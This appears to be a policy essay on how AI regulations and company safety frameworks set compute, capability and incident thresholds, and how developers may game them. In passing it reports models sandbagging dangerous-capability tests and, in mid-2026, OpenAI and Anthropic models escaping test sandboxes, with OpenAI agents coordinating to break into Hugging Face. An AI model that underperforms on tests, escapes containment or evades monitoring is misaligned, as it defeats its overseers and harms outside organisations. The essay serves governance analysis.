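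The first link is between compute and capability, but better data, training techniques and designs can all improve models without more compute. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a system to recognise cats in pictures, and a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips. The primer also lists small language models that beat much larger ones, including one with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that outperformed Falcon, which has 180 billion. These language model comparisons are weaker evidence than they look, because a small model trained on far more text can use as much compute as a large one.

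DeepSeek's V3 is a better example. It roughly matched leading American models in the company's own tests, but outside estimates put its training compute at around 3×10<sup>24</sup> operations, less than a third of the EU threshold. GPT-4o, one of the models it matched, took an estimated 3.8×10<sup>25</sup>.

The second link is between capability and risk. Cohere argues that risk also depends on the training data, where people use the model and how carefully the developer has made it safe. A threshold may therefore subject harmless large models to scrutiny, miss harmful small ones and encourage developers to game the compute count. Cohere builds models and has an interest in the outcome, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. It also said in July 2024 that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds, but by the end of that year Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 above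 the EU line.

Heim and Koessler agree with much of this but argue that Hooker misjudges the thresholds' purpose. They think compute should serve only as an initial filter that picks out a small group of models for reporting and testing. The test results then determine which safeguards a model needs. They point out that the American order and the EU Act mostly used compute this way. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold would have to do some paperwork and testing, but the model wouldn't face permanent restrictions. Bommasani and colleagues similarly argue that regulators should not use compute alone, and that if they use it at all, it may work best as a cheap first screen.

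Using compute as a first filter answers the complaint about harmless large models better than the complaint about harmful small ones. Later tests can clear a model that the filter caught by mistake, but nobody runs those tests on a model the filter missed, and gaming produces misses. Heim and Koessler reply that other laws partly cover risky small models, and that the alternatives are worse as a first step because officials can't measure a model's abilities before training or its number of users before release. Their reply is convincing for duties that have to begin early, such as securing a model against theft during training, but less so for duties that begin at release, when capability tests are available.

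Heim and Koessler's recommendation to count only pre-training has held up less well. It would leave the two-stage model in the earlier example at 8×10<sup>24</sup>. One of their reasons is that later stages are small, usually around 1 percent of pre-training and at most about 14 percent, except in one robotics model. If Epoch's account of GPT-5 is right, developers have since moved a substantial share of their training into those stages. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth 5 to 20 times as much compute, which they would account for when choosing the threshold and testing the model. Their practical objection still holds, since measuring every later modification by every company would be very burdensome. California's wording avoids most of that burden by counting only the developer's own modifications.

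### How many models will cross

The number of models above a fixed threshold grows as developers use more compute. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast this number in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They assumed that total AI compute would grow about fourfold a year, that 30 to 40 percent of it would go to training models that developers release, and that this share would be split among models of different sizes in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their middle estimates of the cumulative number of models at the end of each year, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

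| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10<sup>25</sup> | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10<sup>26</sup> | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |

The method estimated 23 models above 10<sup>25</sup> at the end of 2024, while an outside count found 24. Its ranges also contained the actual numbers for 2020 to 2023. These results are reassuring but limited as a test, because the method was built using data from the same years. The database it used also leaves out less prominent models, so its middle estimates are probably too low.

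The number of models with legal duties will also differ from the forecast. It could be lower because a Chinese model available only in China has no duties under EU law, it is unclear whether the Act treats image and video generators as general-purpose models, and some developers may avoid releasing models above the threshold. It could be higher because companies that modify a model can acquire duties of their own, and the forecast doesn't include them.

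As more models cross the threshold, regulators face pressure to raise it, which the Commission has the power to do. Ansari cites researchers who recommend moving the EU line to 10<sup>26</sup>. On Kumar and Manning's middle estimates, that would cut the number of models above it at the end of 2028 from 165 to 81. It would also leave the two-stage model well below the threshold, even with both stages added together, at 1.2×10<sup>25</sup>.

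## Capability thresholds and AI red lines

Officials can use a count of training operations to choose which models to examine, but they rely on tests to learn what those models can do. Developers mostly decide what happens after a test. The leading American companies have each published a safety framework that lists dangerous abilities, sets thresholds for them and describes the safeguards the company promises once a model reaches one. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the major US developers promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to follow these frameworks. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that has accused several of these companies of breaking their promises. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but let them decide what it contains.

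### Who sets the threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. OpenAI wants to prevent severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model is Critical if it can build working attacks on unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI promised to have safeguards in place before releasing a High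 model. For a Critical model, it promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. French employers could misstate the size of their workforce, but the law set the threshold of 50 employees. OpenAI, by contrast, sets the threshold itself, chooses the tests, decides whether a model has reached the threshold, and can rewrite its Preparedness Framework afterwards.

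A capability threshold that a company sets for its own models can fail in three ways. The tests may understate what a model can do. The company may read its own wording narrowly and not apply a safeguard that seems to cover the model. Or the company may change the threshold or the response it triggers.

### Tests that understate ability

OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced vulnerabilities, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model that writes software, describes one test for each skill. The model solves professional hacking puzzles, attacks real flaws in web applications, and works its way through simulated networks. OpenAI will consider the model High only if it reaches a set score on all three tests.

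The result depends heavily on how many tries the model gets. On the simulated networks it gets 16 tries at each scenario, and one success counts as a pass. If it succeeds on each try with probability p, it passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)<sup>16</sup>. For p = 0.1 that is 81 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single try. The higher figure is a better guide to what attackers could do if they can retry unnoticed, and the lower figure is better if defenders would catch them after the first failure.

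Models also stop early or refuse to answer. The security company Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex often gave up or asked for hints despite instructions not to, so the testers made it continue. On one biology test, an earlier model refused or deliberately held back on 30 percent of the questions, which made it look weaker than it was. OpenAI counts such refusals as correct answers when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Models have also sometimes scored low when a high score would have led to restrictions.

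The people running the tests can also have a motive to find that a system falls below a threshold. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety framework, as saying that the framework created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." Crossing certain thresholds would have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors kept building. Karnofsky added that he didn't think the company had made unreasonable calls. His account is good evidence of the pressure because it doesn't flatter his employer, but it isn't evidence that anyone gave in.

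### Narrow readings

In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred the release of any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. According to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent a week later, arguing that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent. That looks like bunching just below the threshold, but one model can't establish a pattern, and a company that was really making its models more honest would also pass through 49 percent.

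Under its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance." In February 2026 Google updated a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6 percent on a test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the mode still ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the earlier evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. The Midas Project infers that the updated mode was already running on the new model. If so, Google relabelled a new model as an old one, but the inference rests on the scores and the timing.

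### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. It was the first model to reach the preset scores on all three cyber tests, and it passed 12 of the 15 simulated-network scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor. Fortune (2026) quoted chief executive Sam Altman as calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". OpenAI was more careful in the system card, writing that it had no definitive evidence that the model was High but couldn't rule it out. The model solved none of a separate set of multi-stage attack scenarios from Irregular.

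Among other things, the rating required OpenAI to have safeguards against misuse by outsiders before it released the model, and safeguards against misalignment if it used the model on a large scale inside the company. A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. OpenAI put misuse safeguards in place, including training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations and checking the identity of people who often used its riskier functions. Its only safeguard for internal use was monitoring that reviewed activity after the fact, which it conceded would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards.

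The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI was confident it had complied. OpenAI argued that the misalignment safeguards were necessary only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to take a long series of actions without human direction. It said in the system card that it had recently realised the framework's wording was ambiguous and would clarify it in future versions.

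The phrase "in conjunction with" does appear in the framework, in a column explaining the risk that a model with both abilities could get past OpenAI's controls. But the next column, which lists OpenAI's duties, requires the misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use without mentioning autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI's reading fits the reason for the safeguard, since the risk column explains why a model's cyber ability would make misalignment dangerous, but it fits the text less well because the list of duties omits the condition.

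Even on OpenAI's reading, somebody had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project objected that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI handled its doubts about the two abilities in opposite ways:

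| | Cyber ability | Long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Three, each with limits that OpenAI listed | Substitutes only |
| Result | Passed all three | Not demonstrated |
| How OpenAI treated the remaining doubt | As if the model had the ability | As if it lacked the ability |

The American chip rule of 2022 also applied only to chips that met two conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by lowering its chips' performance on one of them. OpenAI didn't have to lower anything, because an ability that nobody can measure reliably is easy to leave unproven. No public evidence shows that the company chose its narrow reading to save itself work, and it disclosed the gap in its own report. But that reading didn't change the model's abilities or its use inside the company, so any risk the safeguards would have reduced remained.

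California's attorney general enforces SB 53, and a representative declined to confirm or deny any investigation. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Gallagher. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company write its own plan and change it as needed.

The argument resumed in July 2026, when OpenAI said that its own models were behind a break-in at Hugging Face, another AI company. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had just come out, and a stronger model that the public could not yet use had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. The models had reportedly worked for days without human direction (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). Johnston said that the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy, and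 asked where the safeguards were now. The incident shows that models with long-range autonomy were in use inside OpenAI about five months after the company had treated the ability as absent. It doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability in February, because different models were involved.

Critics also asked whether the models had reached the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to stop development. Calvin thought the unreleased model appeared to meet the definition. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if it did not, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Johnston thought a plain reading supported the critics, but noted that OpenAI might be able to argue otherwise from the words "of all severity levels", since the models might not have used the most serious kind of vulnerability. Those words appear in only one half of the definition.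 The other half covers new strategies against well-defended targets, so whether the models met it depends on how new the attack was and how well defended Hugging Face was. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold, but promised a technical report once it had finished its review.

### Changing the promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to promise that the company would pause if a model reached a given ability without a matching safeguard in place. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that core commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

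Anthropic changed the response openly, so this isn't threshold gaming in the strict sense. But the practical result can be much the same, because a model with the same abilities no longer leads to a pause.

There are two good arguments for dropping the compulsory pause. If a careful company stops and its rivals don't, the world may get the same dangerous models a little later from less careful developers. A compulsory pause also imposes a severe penalty as soon as a model crosses the threshold, and Karnofsky's account suggests that such a penalty can corrupt the measurement. Without that penalty, a company can more easily report honestly that its model is dangerous. But a weaker response also protects people less, and honest reports help only if someone acts on them.

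Gallagher also criticizes the Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document that Anthropic published to comply with SB 53 just before the law took effect. She says it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, so the detailed promises were in a document that the law didn't cover. She argues that outside auditors would change little, because a company can write a standard that is easy to pass.

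In April 2025, OpenAI removed its threshold for persuasion, which had included a Critical level for content persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act on certain beliefs. It said that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, and that it would handle the risk outside its framework, through rules on how its models behave and limits on their use in political campaigns and lobbying. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society has to deal with much of the problem but thought this didn't excuse OpenAI from dealing with its part.

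### Thresholds that developers said they had reached

Companies have also declared that their models reached a threshold when doing so was inconvenient. OpenAI had already treated its recent models as High in biology and applied the matching safeguards. In the report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which preceded GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI wrote that the model didn't reach High in cybersecurity but that it expected models to do so soon.

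OpenAI could have argued that GPT-5.3-Codex still wasn't High after it passed the cyber tests. By OpenAI's own account, a model had to pass all three tests to be High, but passing them didn't prove that it was. OpenAI chose to treat the model as High until it could rule that out. Under this approach a developer gains nothing by leaving a doubt unresolved, although it could still gain from a test that was too hard to pass, because failing any one test rules out High.

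OpenAI applied the same reasoning to Astra, its next major model. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber abilities. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning and was preparing a new version of its framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted that run on August 28 and on September 1 designated the model, by then called GPT-6 Astra, its first at the Critical level. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected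 customers.

These decisions delayed an important product, which is evidence against the idea that developers always keep their models below the threshold. They are weaker evidence of how a developer behaves without public scrutiny, because OpenAI made them within weeks of a public break-in by its own models. A high rating also advertises how capable a model is. OpenAI had promised in its framework to halt development until it had safeguards good enough for a Critical model, but the company itself judged when they were good enough to resume.

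### What AI researchers think of red lines

A red line is a limit that should bring a major response from developers or governments if somebody crosses it. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They were divided over whether red lines were a good way to limit it.

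Even supporters of red lines saw a problem with specifying them. A phrase such as "autonomous self-improvement" describes what people fear, but nobody can say exactly when a system has achieved it. A benchmark score is easy to check, but a model might reach the score without being dangerous, or be dangerous without reaching it. A forecasting researcher told the interviewers that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk.

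OpenAI's framework defines High capability in terms close to the actual harm, but the definition leaves room for argument. Its three cyber tests leave no such room but cover only part of the harm. For example, OpenAI noted that its benchmark of web applications omits flaws in operating systems, which matter more. Combining a broad definition with precise tests is sensible, but the developer then needs a rule for when the two conflict. OpenAI's rule for cyber ability was to be cautious, but it had no such rule for long-range autonomy.

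The researchers also worried about how to check compliance with red lines and when to set them. One at a leading AI company thought it would be "a nightmare" to verify that everyone was complying. Another, who had left such a company, said that setting a line too early could hold back useful work and setting it too late would make it useless when people needed it. A third called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", meaning that they are crude but anyone can see how they work. Five participants clearly preferred transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far companies had automated their research, and often raised it unprompted.

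Seventeen of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for their own use. If they are right, a threshold that applies only when a company releases a model will miss the systems these researchers worry about most. OpenAI's disputed safeguards for internal use are therefore more important than they may first appear.

The study records opinions and does not measure how well red lines work. The interviewers chose the 182 people they invited partly through personal contacts, so those who agreed may differ from other researchers. The interviews took place before Anthropic's rewrite and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, either of which might have changed some participants' views.

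### Red lines between states

Governments may want red lines for one another's AI projects as well. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose an arrangement called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They fear that a state racing to build AI far better than humans at nearly everything would either lose control of it or use it to dominate everyone else. Rivals would find both outcomes intolerable and would sabotage the project first. They argue that if every state expects this, none will attempt such a project.

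*Superintelligence Strategy* describes responses that escalate from spying and covert interference with training to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and then wider hostilities. It recommends that states tell each other in advance what would provoke each step, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a centre that only runs ordinary services. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the paper, has since given an example of a red line: thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. The paper calls this an intelligence recursion, to distinguish it from research in which AI assists people.

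*Refining MAIM* (2025), by the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. It argues that the proposal fails the three that concern the red line: nobody can do the forbidden thing without crossing it, rivals can monitor it, and states can communicate it clearly. AI systems will speed up research gradually, so a state could edge towards full automation without any step that plainly justified sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney make the same objection in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. Nobody can say which level of AI development is too much, whereas a nuclear strike is unmistakable.

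A project could speed up research tenfold without crossing a red line set at full automation. Suppose people still do 5 percent of the research at their usual speed, while AI does the other 95 percent 19 times as fast. The work then takes 0.05 + 0.95/19, or 0.10, of the original time. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a decade of progress fitting into a year at this speed. A government that wanted to stay under the line could keep people doing that 5 percent.

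Both critiques call this "salami slicing", but the comparison with territorial disputes is loose. A state that seizes a reef deliberately takes territory from a rival, whereas developers would automate AI research step by step even if no other government were watching, because each step saves them time. This gradual automation is more like the plant's leaking seals, although a government that learned where its rival's red line was could begin to steer it.

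Rivals may also fail to see how far a project has come. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a government might mistake a large purchase of chips for a bid for dominance and attack a harmless project, or it might miss a new method that needs few chips. The article's example of the second error is DeepSeek's R1 model, which caught senior American officials off guard in January 2025. Inspections would reduce both errors, but MIRI points out that the deterrence proposal relies on the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, while states need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

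In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to their critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend intelligence recursion as a usable line. They say most projections have it taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja add that laws often use vague words such as "reasonable", and that tax law, which mostly avoids them, is particularly fragile.

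The evidence on bunching partly supports critics of precise thresholds, since taxpayers do cluster just below them. But the critics overstate the contrast between exact rules and vague ones. American tax judges also use broad doctrines, such as treating a series of steps as one transaction, because taxpayers exploit exact rules. The critics' nuclear example concerns a single catastrophic attack, while they are worried about small steps. In the South China Sea, uncertainty about what would count as an armed attack has not prevented years of ramming and water cannon use.

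A vague threshold benefits whoever interprets it. When OpenAI found its own framework ambiguous, it could adopt the less demanding reading. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the rival interprets the line, so a government that relied on a generous reading would risk an attack on its data centres. This makes a vague line harder to game, but also more dangerous for a government that doesn't intend to cross it and can't tell where its rival thinks the line is.

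MIRI would rather draw the lines much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating computing power in data centres. Other governments could monitor these activities more easily and would have time to respond before a project became dangerous. MIRI accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja don't rule out earlier lines and think inspections under their scheme could help states commit to them. But better methods can make up for weaker chips, as they did with DeepSeek's V3, so states would have to keep lowering such limits and agree on each new level.

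## Incident triggers and AI harms that never add up to one event

Compute and capability thresholds apply before a model has hurt anyone, while incident triggers usually apply afterwards. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that companies know much more than governments about AI and its risks, and that mandatory incident reports help close this gap. How much they help depends on what legally counts as an incident.

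### What developers must report

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, lists four kinds:

- **Compromised weights:** someone gets unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
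- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- **Deception:** a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception doesn't count if it occurs in a test designed to elicit it.

The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, "arising from a single incident". The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer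 or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, but its deadline is much shorter. According to IRMI, which publishes guidance on risk and insurance, a developer has 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer therefore can't gain time by delaying its formal conclusion.

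The EU sets a lower threshold. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a "serious incident" under the AI Act as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One death is enough, and the definition sets no minimum financial loss.

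The deadlines in the European Commission's *Article 73* bind only providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55, which the European Commission (2025) left out of its draft guidance on Article 73. Their deadlines come from the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

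| Rule | Usual deadline | Shorter deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours | 24 hours for the same risk |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days | 10 days for a death; 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| EU code, general-purpose models | 15 days | 10 days for a death; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure |

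### One failure or ten thousand

Suppose companies let AI agents built on a frontier model make payments without supervision, and an agent moves $1.2 billion of a bank's money into accounts it has no right to use. This would be theft if a person had done it, and the loss is above $1 billion, so the developer must report it to California within 15 days.

Now suppose that agents built on the same model make 10,000 unauthorized transfers of $120,000 each, at 10,000 different firms, over a year. The firms also lose $1.2 billion in total. But if the failures are unconnected, each is a separate incident far below the threshold, and the developer does not have to report any of them.

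The problem mainly concerns financial losses. California's provision on loss of control has no minimum number of victims, so a single injury can trigger it. But a model that follows its instructions and gives thousands of patients bad medical advice isn't out of control, and none of the other provisions obviously covers it.

The phrase "single incident" also limits what large developers must cover in the safety frameworks they publish. The scattered losses aren't a catastrophic risk in the legal sense, so a framework doesn't have to address them.

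SB 53 doesn't define "single incident". If one software flaw had caused all 10,000 transfers, a prosecutor could argue that they were one incident. But the developer makes the first judgement, and it has a reason to count them as 10,000 separate incidents.

Legislators could close the gap by adding wording after "a single incident", such as "or a series of incidents within 12 months involving the same model and similar conduct". This would also cover gradual harm that nobody is deliberately keeping below the threshold, as with the plant's leaking seals. A rule limited to incidents with a common cause would still leave out the unconnected failures.

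The wording alone would give a late warning. If the transfers were spread evenly over the year, losses would pass $1 billion with the 8,334th, about ten months in. A $100 million threshold for a series would require a report after about a month. But with any fixed threshold, a model used 100 times as much as another with the same failure rate would reach it 100 times sooner, even though each use is no more dangerous. The developer would also have to learn of losses at its customers' firms, which it often can't see.

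EU law has a way of counting scattered harm. A "widespread infringement" can be an unlawful practice by one operator that harms people's collective interests in at least three member states at the same time. The definition has no minimum loss per victim. However, it covers only breaches of laws that protect individuals, and the two-day deadline attached to it applies only to high-risk systems. The definition would probably not cover payment agents that lose companies' money.

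Under the EU code, developers may put several similar incidents in one report, but each must already be serious. The code also calls for data on near misses, but only those connected to a serious incident. Neither provision adds small harms together. In California, state officials must recommend updates every year to SB 53's definitions of the models and developers it covers, but this duty doesn't extend to its definition of an incident.

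### The incidents of 2026

According to KQED, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in to its systems on July 16, 2026, and counted more than 17,000 automated actions. Days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had found a shared message board and that 700 of them joined the attack, trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test.

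On August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. He seems to be right about most of the definition. OpenAI lost control of its models, but there were no reports of injuries or of damage anywhere near $1 billion.

The provision on deception is less clear. The agents got past their developer's controls, and the exemption for tests may not help OpenAI, because the test measured hacking skill and wasn't designed to elicit deception. But a prosecutor would have to show that the models deceived OpenAI itself and that their behaviour demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. LawAI concluded that whether the break-in had to be reported under the laws of California, New York and Illinois "seems far from clear". Snow's office receives the reports, so his view carries weight, but the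 attorney general enforces the act and could read it differently. New York's law wasn't yet in force, and its definition of catastrophic risk would have left much the same doubt.

European rules come closer to covering the attack. The code lists cyberattacks among the serious breaches that developers must report within five days of learning that their model was involved. But the AI Act's definitions override the code's where they differ, and under the Act a break-in may not count as a serious incident unless it seriously harmed property or infringed people's rights. KQED reported that it was unclear whether the attackers had taken customer data. The Act also excludes models used only for research or development before their release, which may exempt the unreleased model but not GPT-5.6 Sol. The Act's confidentiality rules apply to these reports, so the public may never learn whether OpenAI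 filed one.

Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had also broken out of tests and entered the systems of three outside organizations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reported that none of the summer's breakouts triggered California's law. The deception provision seems less likely to cover Anthropic's breakouts than OpenAI's. Anadolu Agency (July 2026) reported that Anthropic had misconfigured the tests, and a model that gets out through its developer's mistake hasn't necessarily deceived anyone. In Europe the same five-day deadline could apply, but there is the same doubt about how serious the breaches were.

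Anadolu Agency also reported that the tests dated back to April. California's 15 days run from discovery, so a developer that doesn't check its test records closely can go months before the 15 days begin.

In a case involving an Australian Medicare portal, notice came weeks after OpenAI knew. That would have missed New York's 72-hour deadline and the EU code's five-day deadline, if either had applied. Whether California's rule applied depends on the same tests of injury, damage and deception, and the act gives government portals no special treatment.

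Even a report filed on time might not have reached the Australians. Developers report to officials in Sacramento, New York or Brussels, and the reporting rules don't generally require them to warn the organization whose systems a model has entered. Australia's data-breach law generally requires whoever holds the personal information to give notice, which they can't do until they know about the breach. A quick warning to the victim therefore depends on the developer's goodwill or on other laws.

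In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. According to Engadget, the proposal would require monitoring of models in training or testing for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the act, also considers the gap a mistake. OpenAI's wording would suit the Hugging Face case well, because it depends on what a model does and doesn't require a billion-dollar loss. It would not address the 10,000 payment failures, because an agent can misuse access its owner gave it without breaking into anything.

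### Relying on resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue instead that policy should concentrate on resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong, and on learning from observed harm. They are sceptical of policies based on forecasts of catastrophe, such as restricting who may have powerful models.

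Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy gradually because organizations take years to change how they work, which would leave time to notice failures and fix them. They also think many harms are best stopped outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for a sales campaign or a fraud, but an email provider can filter fraudulent messages whoever wrote them. Such defences are useful even if forecasts about AI turn out to be wrong.

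Resilience has another advantage where thresholds can be gamed, because developers can't avoid it by staying below a number. A bank that requires a second person to approve large payments has that protection whether the developer's model was trained with 9×10<sup>24</sup> operations or 9×10<sup>26</sup>. The Hugging Face case offers some support, since the company announced the break-in before OpenAI said that its models were responsible.

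The same case counts against the argument about speed. The models did their damage during testing, and one of them hadn't been released, so slow adoption by businesses gave Hugging Face no extra time. Hugging Face is a software company with skilled engineers, and many other organizations would need longer to notice an intruder. A delayed warning from the developer leaves them less time to fix the weakness.

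Scattered harm is harder to address with a strategy of responding to what people observe. If each of the 10,000 firms would have to spend $150,000 to find out why it lost $120,000, none would investigate, and each would write off the loss as ordinary fraud or error. The neighbour who gives up each strip of garden because a lawsuit would cost more is in the same position. A resilient firm may absorb the loss so easily that nobody asks about it. Some harms, such as a gradual loss of trust in what people read, don't appear in anyone's accounts.

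Narayanan and Kapoor address harms of this kind. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, social problems such as inequality and the erosion of trust matter more than catastrophes. They also want governments to monitor how people use AI and how it fails, so they would probably reply that pooled data would reveal harms that no single victim can see.

The statistics support that reply. Suppose each firm normally has about four unexplained payment losses a year, and chance alone moves that number up or down by about two. Managers at one firm could not distinguish one extra loss from chance. Across 10,000 firms, however, the normal total is 40,000, and chance moves it by only about 200. One extra loss per firm adds 10,000 to the total, which is 50 times the usual variation, so anyone with all the records would easily see the increase.

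A 25 percent rise doesn't show what caused it, because criminals might have become more active that year. Investigators would need records of which payments an AI agent made, and a comparison with similar firms that didn't use agents. Somebody would then have to act on the result. A $5 million inquiry would be well worth the money if it prevented another year of losses, but only a regulator or an industry body is likely to pay for it.

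Someone would also have to create the pooled records. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting adverse events once AI is in wide use, partly because existing regulators could then act on many of the problems it uncovered. California and New York will both produce yearly summaries of incident reports, but developers only have to report events that meet the narrow definition of a critical safety incident, so the summaries would also omit the 10,000 failures. For resilience to work against scattered harm, developers and their customers will have to report far smaller failures than these laws now require.

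## Trigger designs that resist gaming

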